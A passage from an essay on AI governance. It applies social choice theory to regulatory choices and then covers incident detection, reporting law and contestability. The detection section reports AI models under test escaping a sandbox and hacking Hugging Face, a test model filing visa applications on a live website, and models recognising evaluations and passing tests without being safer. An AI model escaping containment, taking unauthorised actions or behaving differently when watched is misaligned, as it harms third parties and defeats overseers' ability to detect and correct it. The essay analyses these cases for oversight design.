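Some political theorists argue that discussion can bring people closer to ranking options along a common line, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. That would help if the three disagreed only about how strict the rules should be. But the campaigner cares most about stopping a dangerous release, the libertarian about state power and the founder about being able to plan. None of them is confused, and discussion might only make these differences clearer. Distributing AI's gains causes further trouble. Sen (1999) points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people mainly want a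 bigger share for themselves, as in dividing a cake. Excluding the founder's ranking as inadmissible would remove the cycle, but the collective ranking would then ignore her preferences.

Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to have people grade the options instead of only ranking them. Suppose the campaigner calls L good, D acceptable and S terrible. The libertarian calls D good, S poor and L terrible, and the founder calls S good, L poor and D terrible. These grades imply the same rankings that produced the cycle, but D now wins because its median grade is acceptable, while the median for both L and S is poor. Ranking options by median grade meets Arrow's conditions once those conditions are rewritten for grades.

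The grades have to mean the same thing to everyone, though. If the campaigner graded more harshly and called D poor, all three options would tie, even though her opinion of D was the same. When people may have very different thresholds for each grade, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again. Two people who call an arrangement acceptable may mean very different chances of disaster, even if using the word seems easier than choosing a number.

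### Whose unit counts for how much

Rankings also leave out who is badly off. Suppose a policy takes money from Peter and gives it to Paul. Paul will favour the policy and Peter will oppose it, whichever of them is rich and whichever is poor. Someone who sees only their preferences cannot tell whether the policy takes from the rich or from the poor.

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen traces this view to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on excluding such comparisons. If we can compare people's welfare, some rules meet all of Arrow's other requirements.

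Even if we measure the strength of each person's preferences, we can't compare options by adding up the scores unless we know how large one person's unit is compared with another's. Suppose Ann gives L a score of 1 and D a score of 0, while Bob gives L 0 and D 0.6. The sum favours L by 1 to 0.6. If we double Bob's scale, D wins by 1.2 to 1, although Bob's preferences haven't changed.

Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that different kinds of comparison between people support different rules. If we can compare only gains and losses, such as whether Ann gains more from licensing than Bob loses, the only rules that still meet the conditions are weighted sums, and treating everyone alike leaves the utilitarian sum. If we can compare only levels, such as whether Ann is worse off than Bob, then treating everyone alike and giving the worse off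 at least as much weight as the better off leaves maximin.

To use the sum of square roots, a prioritarian who can compare both gains and levels must also know where zero is, meaning which lives are so bad that the scale starts there. In the earlier table, the sum was higher for strict rules, with 10 for each group, than for light rules, with 25 and 1. Adding 100 to every number leaves the gaps between people unchanged, but the sum is then higher for light rules, by 21.2 to 21.0. Roberts draws a similar conclusion about inequality. If a rule that relies only on comparisons of levels and gains ranks welfare of 8 and 14 as equal to 10 for each of two people, it must also rank 6 and 18 as equal to 10 each, so its aversion to inequality cannot increase as inequality grows.

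A common way to fix the units is to set everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0, which makes Ann and Bob tie. They would also tie if Ann stood to lose her life and Bob a slightly better phone, so this convention gives a definite answer by ignoring how much is at stake for each person. Asking people to report their own stakes gives them a reason to exaggerate. Relying on how satisfied they feel can understate their losses because, as Sen argues, people who have long been deprived may adjust their desires to their deprivation. A panel could instead choose a scale based on health, income or capabilities, but its members would have to agree on how to weigh those things and whose welfare to count.

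### Harsanyi's case for adding

John Harsanyi offered an argument for the utilitarian sum in 1955. It applies to choices between gambles, such as the fast regime for AI. Harsanyi assumed that every person maximises expected utility and that a planner choosing for them does too. He also assumed that when everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. It follows that the planner's utility has the form

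W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is the weight that the planner gives it. With a suitable condition on shared preferences, the weights are positive.

The earlier coin toss for 25 or 1 shows why, if we replace the two groups with two people. Each expects 13, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain 13 each, and the planner must be too. Because she maximises expected utility, she values the toss at the midpoint between her values for heads and tails, so she must value a certain 13 each at that midpoint as well. A function that does this for every pair of outcomes has to be a weighted sum, plus or minus a constant. The sum of square roots doesn't, because it gives a certain 13 each a higher value than the toss.

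A prioritarian would reply that the example is a reason to reject Harsanyi's assumptions. The toss is sure to leave one person badly off, and the two people's indifference beforehand does not help the loser afterwards. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that the theorem set off a large debate about its ethical meaning and about distribution. One dispute is over what the utilities measure. In the theorem they represent people's choices between gambles, and a further argument is needed to show that they measure how well a life goes.

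The theorem also doesn't give everyone an equal weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a result of this kind could do so only if the scales of people's utilities already had a meaning, which brings back the problem of Ann's and Bob's units. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows, however, that a planner who departs only slightly from the unanimity condition still ends up close to a weighted sum.

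The main difficulty in applying Harsanyi's approach to AI is that it assumes people agree on the probability of each outcome under each arrangement, p(s | a) in the formula for expected welfare, and differ only in how much they would like the outcomes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, object that much political disagreement is about facts. Everyone wants peace and prosperity, they write, but people have very different views on how to achieve them.

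### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a bill would create a federal AI agency. Ann wants AI to slow down and Bob wants it to speed up. Ann puts the chance that the agency will slow AI by holding back new models at 90%. Bob puts it at 10% and expects the agency to speed AI up by replacing differing state laws. Both value doing nothing at 0, and their units of value are comparable.

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
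|---|---|---|---|
| If the bill slows AI | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| If the bill speeds AI up | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| What each expects from the bill | +0.7 | +0.7 | |

Ann expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and Bob expects the same gain because his probabilities and payoffs are the reverse of hers. Both support the bill, yet their total welfare will fall by 1 whatever the agency does. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, because people agree on what to do only because they disagree about both facts and values.

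Giving Ann and Bob unequal weights doesn't easily justify the bill. As long as neither counts for more than twice as much as the other, the weighted total is below zero whether AI slows down or speeds up, so it doesn't matter which is more likely. A planner who adds up welfare can support the bill only if she largely takes one side, either by giving Ann's welfare more than twice the weight of Bob's and thinking that slowing is likely, or by giving Bob's more than twice the weight of Ann's and thinking that slowing is unlikely.

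Two general results confirm that this is hard to avoid. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs and its values from its members' values, then maximises expected utility. They proved that if the group must adopt any belief that all members share, and must never choose an option when everyone would prefer another, it has to take its beliefs from a single member. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a related theorem he proved in 1995. An observer who is rational in the same sense as the people she observes, and who respects their unanimous strict preferences, has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If she must also respect unanimous indifference, the conditions contradict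 each other. Both results need technical assumptions, which roughly ensure that people's views differ enough.

Mongin responds that the observer should not always respect unanimity. She needs reasons for her ranking, and she can draw only on the reasons of the people she observes. When those reasons conflict, as Ann's and Bob's do, she has no reason to support the bill just because both of them do, and no automatic reason to oppose it. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the same point with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, each at least 85% sure that he will win. An observer who always respected unanimity would rank the duel above no duel.

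Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, they arise whenever two people assign different probabilities and have opposite preferences between at least two outcomes. They also arise when people choose institutions. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want an amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Both sides therefore support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. At least one side is wrong about the electorate, and their agreement on the rule only hides their disagreement about the amendment.

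This is a reason to check what the members of any broad coalition for AI regulation expect regulation to do. In 2026, the heads of leading AI companies agreed that Washington should regulate them. Their agreement would be partly spurious if some expected federal rules to restrain the industry, others expected the rules to protect it from the states, and each group would have opposed the rules the other expected. A poll showing support for "a federal AI agency" would have the same weakness unless the pollsters also asked what people thought the agency would do.

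Defenders of unanimity can reply that if Ann and Bob both want the bill, nobody has grounds to complain when it passes. This is a better argument for the legislature's right to pass the bill than for the bill itself. Mongin makes a similar distinction between unanimous preferences, which are meant to show that an option is better, and the democratic principle that decisions should come from the people. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for the democratic principle too, but not serious enough to call it into question.

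### Counting agreement only where beliefs are shared

Gilboa and colleagues keep a narrower version of the unanimity condition. If everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome under two options and is indifferent between the options, society must be indifferent too. Society no longer has to follow agreement that rests on different probabilities. They prove that society's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities. With equal weights, society would give slowing a 50% chance and reject the bill that Ann and Bob both support.

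The impossibility disappears, but society may now overrule a choice that everyone supports. The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's beliefs should get, and even ensuring that nobody is ignored requires further conditions. Giving a careful forecast and a wild guess the same weight would be hard to defend, but weighting people by expertise restarts the dispute over who the experts are.

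Averaging can also go badly wrong when people know different things. Mongin shows this with two people who each secretly draw a ball from an urn, and the same problem could easily arise in AI auditing. Suppose two auditors each inspect one of two safeguards. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of being faulty, and a disaster will happen if and only if both are. An auditor who finds a fault puts the chance of disaster at 10%, the chance that the other safeguard is also faulty. If both auditors report 10%, the average is 10%. But an auditor who found no fault would report zero, so both must have found faults, and disaster is certain.

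The narrower unanimity condition is open to the same objection. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes cases of complementary ignorance, in which two people assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of a bet only because each lacks what the other knows. The auditors could solve their problem by talking to each other, but people in a deep disagreement often can't solve theirs that way.

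Averages of beliefs also respond badly to new evidence, because the result depends on whether people update before or after their beliefs are combined. Suppose Ann and Bob learn something that is four times as likely if the agency will slow AI as it is if the agency will speed AI up. Ann's 90% rises to about 97% and Bob's 10% to about 31%, for an average of 64%. If society had first averaged their beliefs to 50% and then learned the same thing, it would have arrived at 80%.

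*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves that only one family of rules avoids this while also maximising expected utility, respecting a minimal form of unanimity and responding smoothly to changes in people's views. These rules still add up people's values, but they combine beliefs by multiplying probabilities and rescaling the result, which gives 80% in the example in either order. However, if anyone with a positive weight assigns an outcome a probability of zero, society must do the same. One person who is certain that AI could never cause a catastrophe could therefore remove catastrophe from the calculation.

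### Leaving some pairs unranked

All these rules are meant to rank every pair of arrangements. Sen proposed a less demanding approach that can leave some pairs unranked. Economists had mostly assumed that people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all, but *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) examined the possibilities in between. In Sen's example, we can be sure that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing how to put everyone's welfare on one exact scale.

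In the example of Ann and Bob's scores, L has a higher total than D as long as one of Bob's units is worth less than about 1.67 of Ann's. If everyone agrees that it is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of Ann's, they can rank L above D without agreeing on an exact number. If some people think it could be worth 2 of Ann's, L and D stay unranked until someone narrows the range.

The method also works when people disagree about the social welfare function. In the earlier table of three policies, a utilitarian and a prioritarian disagree about whether light rules are better with or without compensation. Both rank light rules with compensation above strict rules, so they can drop strict rules without settling their dispute. Someone who uses maximin would object, because strict rules do best for the worst off. A panel can rank fewer pairs of policies as it admits more views.

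People can also give ranges instead of exact probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of the agency slowing AI could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and Bob thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. At 40%, Ann expects to lose 0.8 from the bill, and Bob expects the same loss at 60%. Neither can say that the bill is definitely better than doing nothing, so their spurious agreement disappears. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) reports that earlier work in this setting showed that society can respect unanimous preferences and still count everyone's values if at least one probability falls within everyone's range.

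Kurata and Nakamura then ask whether society should also respect shared doubts, and find that the problem comes back. In their example, two politicians consider a reform that would give one of them 30 and the other −70, depending on events that nobody can predict. Both think the chance of either result is between 20% and 80%. Neither will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because at the favourable end of the range each expects to gain 10. If society adopted their doubt, it could not make that judgment either, even though the reform loses 40 in total whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that always adopts shared doubts must usually ignore the values of everyone but one person, even if everybody has the same range of probabilities.

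One remedy is for society to adopt people's shared doubts only when they agree about how good the relevant outcomes are. For every combination of probabilities that its members find plausible, one from each person, society must then keep some average. This stops it from discarding inconvenient forecasts, but someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe might be anywhere from 1% to 75% would keep society's range wide and leave many arrangements unranked.

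*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) recommends something similar for AI systems that cities use in planning public spaces. A city would keep a register of residents' values and a log of disagreements, rather than reducing those values to one score, and would negotiate standards that it could later revise. In studies in Montréal, residents agreed more about visible features of streets than about how inclusive the streets were, and structured discussion narrowed some disagreements without ending them. Mushkani also used residents' preferences to train an image generator. When residents compared it with the original model, they preferred the new one in 700 judgments and the old one in 300, and had no preference in 1,100. They therefore favored the new model in 70% of the judgments that stated a preference, but in only a third of all judgments. Anyone reporting a single score would have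 to choose between those figures. These studies concern streets and images, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing a national regulator, whose effects people cannot judge just by looking.

An incomplete ranking also has the drawback of favoring the current arrangement, which stays in place if a legislature can't rank it against an alternative and does nothing. Anyone who benefits from the current arrangement therefore has a reason to keep the range of admissible views wide. Sen's method can shorten the list of options, but people still need a way to choose among those that remain.

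Arrow's theorem and other impossibility results show that no rule can rank every set of options for every possible group of people while meeting all the conditions at once. Some political scientists, following William Riker, go too far when they take Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. A ruling party would also go too far if it used impossibility results as an excuse for ignoring minorities, which Gilboa and colleagues worry could happen. Sen adds that impossibility results are bound to lie close to useful ones, because a theorist singles out one rule by adding conditions until only that rule is left, and one more condition would leave none.

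People who rank L, D and S differently can still agree on many other comparisons. Suppose someone proposes an agency with the same powers as under ordinary licensing (L) but no stated standard for approval. The campaigner, the libertarian and the founder could all agree that developers would have to guess what the agency wanted, and that it would more often approve dangerous models and refuse safe ones. If each of them then ranks this agency below L, their agreement rests on shared beliefs about its effects, and they can reject the proposal even though their votes on L, D and S still form a cycle.

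## Detection: whether mistakes come to light

Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can challenge or repair it, so procedural criteria start with detection. For a mistake to come to light, someone has to observe it, have a reason to report it, reach a body that will listen, and be believed. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of mistakes come to light.

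In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents took part in the tests and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel, so there was plenty to observe. By May 26 the models had reached the open web, and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The break-in began 44 days later, on July 9, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found the intruder and shut it out by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s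 Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Broken rules and bad rules

SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said this incident fell below the threshold. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. The first three require that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

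The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Someone could therefore argue that OpenAI should have reported the break-in under the fourth heading, but they would have to show both the deception and the increased risk.

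If the officials are right, an inspector checking whether OpenAI had obeyed the reporting rule would have found nothing wrong. The information a rule asks for is enough to detect that someone has broken it, but detecting that the rule itself is bad takes other information, which in this case came from the victim. From 2027, SB 53 provides for an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it applies to, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. New York's equivalent law is better designed in this respect because its oversight office must include any recommended changes to the law in its periodic reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

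### Michigan's fraud detector

A bad rule can survive for years even when the people it harms notice immediately. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment claims by comparing them with employers' records. If an employer had reported someone's pay for a whole quarter, MiDAS could spread it evenly over the weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden earnings. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

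Until August 2015, MiDAS made many of these findings without human review. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. It disclosed that figure in December 2016, more than three years after the system started.

The claimants had seen the mistake and had good reason to report it. But a wrongly accused person who denies fraud sounds much like a guilty one, and each claimant knew only one case. Lawyers who saw many cases could recognize the pattern, and claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. Individual appeals, which belong under contestability, could correct one finding at a time without revealing how many others were wrong. Officials could have discovered the problem with little effort. If the error rate was the same from the start, an official who checked ten findings at random in the first month could have expected about nine to be wrong.

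### Faults found, false alarms and delay

Three numbers describe how well a check works: the share of faults it finds, the share of sound systems it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate), and the delay between the start of a fault and its discovery.

Suppose an agency checks 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 are seriously faulty. The check finds 80% of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

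| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously faulty | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 8 of about 58 alarms are true. The other 86% are false, even though the check wrongly flags only one sound system in twenty, because sound systems far outnumber faulty ones. MiDAS's 93% was also a share of alarms, so we can't work out from it alone how many honest claimants the software flagged. A fairly accurate check can produce a figure like that when fraud is rare. The damage came from treating MiDAS's alarms as findings of fraud.

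A second check of the flagged systems makes the alarms much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it flags about 6 of the 8 faulty systems again but only 2 or 3 of the sound ones, so about 72% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the two checks together find 64% of the faults, compared with 80% for the first check alone.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will interpret the same alarm differently. Suppose a check finds 80% of faulty systems and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 systems are faulty, 64% of the alarms will be true, compared with about 14% if only 10 are faulty. But two evaluators can agree on the check's detection and false-alarm rates without agreeing on how common faults are, which makes these rates useful when they disagree deeply.

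The 80% is harder to establish, since nobody has a list of the faults that everyone missed. An agency can plant known faults and count how many the check finds. It can also have two teams check separately and compare their results. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about 5 remain. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for both teams to see.

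### Who must tell whom

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final form of New York's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Who | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, California | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
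| Frontier developers, California | Incidents that put lives at imminent risk | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Large frontier developers, California | Summaries of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Frontier developers, New York | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |

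New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A company that takes six weeks to decide would therefore have six weeks and three days to report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the two states also define catastrophic risk in the same way, so a shorter deadline alone may do little to bring more incidents to light. In November, California's advisers recommended a wider definition of reportable incidents and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

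The duty to report on internal use matters when comparing licensing (L) with disclosure (D). An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and a licence needed only for release would not have applied to it, however strict the agency was.

Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. California's confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts reports from both developers and the public. But SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports and only permits it to review the public's, so reports from outsiders are less certain to be reviewed.

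The public learns little from incident reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary without names. With so few companies at the frontier, a detailed summary would often reveal which company it was about, so the state will probably have to keep it vague. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

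The United States has no comparable federal system yet. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing a way to do it. The practices that federal agencies published the next day were voluntary.

### Insiders and auditors

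Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where a company knows about a danger and keeps quiet. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. These employees may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on what they have done about each disclosure.

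These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The November recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former employees.

Even protected employees may not use reporting channels. Preliminary results in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* indicate that very few insiders at AI companies trust the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report. One said they wouldn't currently try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. California already has a hotline and a portal, so part of the problem may be that employees haven't heard of them.

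Auditors can look for mistakes without waiting for someone to report them. Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, under SB 315, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. The audits begin in 2028. In 2026, California passed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organizations and another that creates a public register of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But neither law requires companies to use an auditor, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports.

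A register of AI systems lets people find out which systems are making decisions about them, whereas a register of auditors helps companies and officials find qualified people. Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of AI systems since 2020. These registers can't reveal a fault by themselves, but they help researchers and journalists decide which systems to investigate.

An auditor also needs access and independence. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would work as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to employees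 it had not approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The November recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. There is good evidence for this approach from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories' auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.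 Measuring chimney smoke is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model is safe.

### What makes people report

Aviation has the longest experience with voluntary reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

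The US government responded with a national reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the incident involved an accident or a crime. Before the pandemic, the system received more than 100,000 reports a year.

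Reporting rules can greatly affect how many mistakes come to light. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year until a 2001 law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. In the first year under the new system, they filed more than 900. Greater danger in the air is unlikely to explain an increase that large. The law changed three things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

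Reporting on medical devices was worse. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in US hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals had no duty to report problems at the time, and they were less likely to report the more serious ones. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices.

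SB 53 keeps developers' reports confidential but gives the developers no immunity. Some report anyway. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. But a company may hesitate to report if it expects its reports to appear in a lawsuit. Full immunity, however, would let a careless developer escape liability by confessing. Aviation compromises by protecting people who report honest mistakes before the mistakes cause an accident. A similar rule for AI would protect prompt reports of near misses and punish concealment much more heavily than SB 53 does.

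### When the numbers stop meaning much

A low number of reports can mean that there are few faults or that people aren't reporting them. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents while telling investigators about more than 80. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that every major AI lab has found the same problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That seems at least partly right. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the July attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

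Ranking companies or arrangements by their number of reported incidents would therefore reward those that don't look for incidents, and self-governance (S) could easily rank first. A better measure is the share of faults found by outsiders that the company had already reported. If auditors find ten faults and the company had reported nine of them, a low incident total is reassuring. If it had reported only one, the low total probably reflects underreporting.

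The main objection to measuring detection at all is that the parties being measured adapt. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. With AI, the article argues, nobody has to plan the cheating. Frontier models can recognize that they are being evaluated and can learn to do well on a test without becoming safer.

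In the example of 1,000 systems, suppose half of the faulty ones behave well whenever they recognize a test. The check now finds 4 faults instead of 8, and the number of alarms falls from about 58 to about 54. An agency that looked only at the number of alarms might think AI had become slightly safer.

The article recommends using several measures, evaluators with different incentives, and regular independent reviews of whether each test still measures what it was meant to measure. The Volkswagen emissions case supports the first two recommendations. Volkswagen's software was written to recognize laboratory tests, so it did not hide the emissions when researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The equivalent for AI is monitoring systems in use, which, according to the article, is much less developed than testing before release.

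More checks also mean more false alarms. If an agency runs three independent checks like the one above and investigates every system that any of them flags, it will find about 99% of the faults, but it will also investigate 14% of the sound systems, or about 140 of them. That may be acceptable if an investigation takes a day, but not if every flagged system has to be switched off for months.

The article also proposes a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a test expires unless someone shows that it still works. This would stop companies from relying on a test that their models have learned to pass. But if a legislature can't agree on a replacement, the old test will lapse with nothing in its place, and deep disagreement makes this especially likely. It would be safer to keep the old test running until a new one is ready, but stop accepting a pass as proof of safety.

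## Contestability: whether those affected can challenge a decision

Michigan's benefits claimants could see that the fraud findings against them were wrong, but seeing a mistake doesn't help the person it harms unless she can make someone reconsider. Suppose a housing agency screens applications with an AI system and turns a woman down because the system has confused her with someone else. She can challenge the refusal effectively only if six conditions hold:

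- **Notice:** she learns that the agency has refused her, that an AI system played a part and that she can object.
- **Intelligible reasons:** she learns enough to know what to dispute. A score of 412 tells her nothing, but "our records show an eviction in 2023" does.
- **Standing:** the rules recognize her as someone who may bring a challenge.
- **An independent body:** the person who hears her case did not make the decision and doesn't answer to whoever did.
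- **A deadline:** she gets an answer while there are still apartments to let.
- **Power to change the result:** the body can overturn the refusal, and not just advise the agency to think again.

Researchers divide the process of challenging a decision in similar ways. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls for accessible challenge, impartial review and effective redress. However the process is divided, a high average score is not enough, because an arrangement that fails one condition may give the person affected nothing, even if it fully meets the others.

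Adding a human reviewer does not by itself meet these conditions. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, report the argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough if the person affected cannot exchange arguments with that human about her case. The burden of proof also matters, because the woman would struggle to prove that nobody ever evicted her, whereas the agency can easily produce the record it relied on. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) therefore puts the burden on whoever operates the system.

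The same article describes a choice first set out by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban. Lawmakers can write notice requirements and time limits into the law, or they can state only that people have a right to contest a decision and leave the details to others. The second approach adapts more easily to new technology, but the company receiving the complaints may end up writing the procedure.

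### Decisions, rules and arrangements

A person can win an appeal without changing the rule that harmed them. Australia's "robodebt" scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to calculate whether they had been overpaid benefits, much as Michigan's software had done with quarterly pay. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals ruled several times that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants could not cite them. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

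| Target of the challenge | One person | A group |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | A claimant appeals against her own debt | Claimants sue together for repayment |
| A rule | A claimant asks a court to declare averaging unlawful | A charity asks for the same ruling on behalf of all claimants |
| The whole arrangement | A citizen petitions the legislature | A campaign presses for an outside regulator |

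*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) says that most formal procedures for challenging AI decisions serve only individuals disputing a single decision. It argues that groups also need ways to challenge decisions, partly because many individuals lack the time and money. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports this argument, because exposing it took individual complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission.

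Easier access to the courts would not be enough, because a court can act against a harmful use of AI only if that use breaks a legal limit. Cohen and Suzor conclude that groups need to help write the rules as well as enforce them.

Companies' own appeal systems tend to cover only particular decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, reviews the company's rulings on posts and gives reasons. Abiri points out that such a body can make the way Meta moderates speech more acceptable without justifying Meta's power over public debate.

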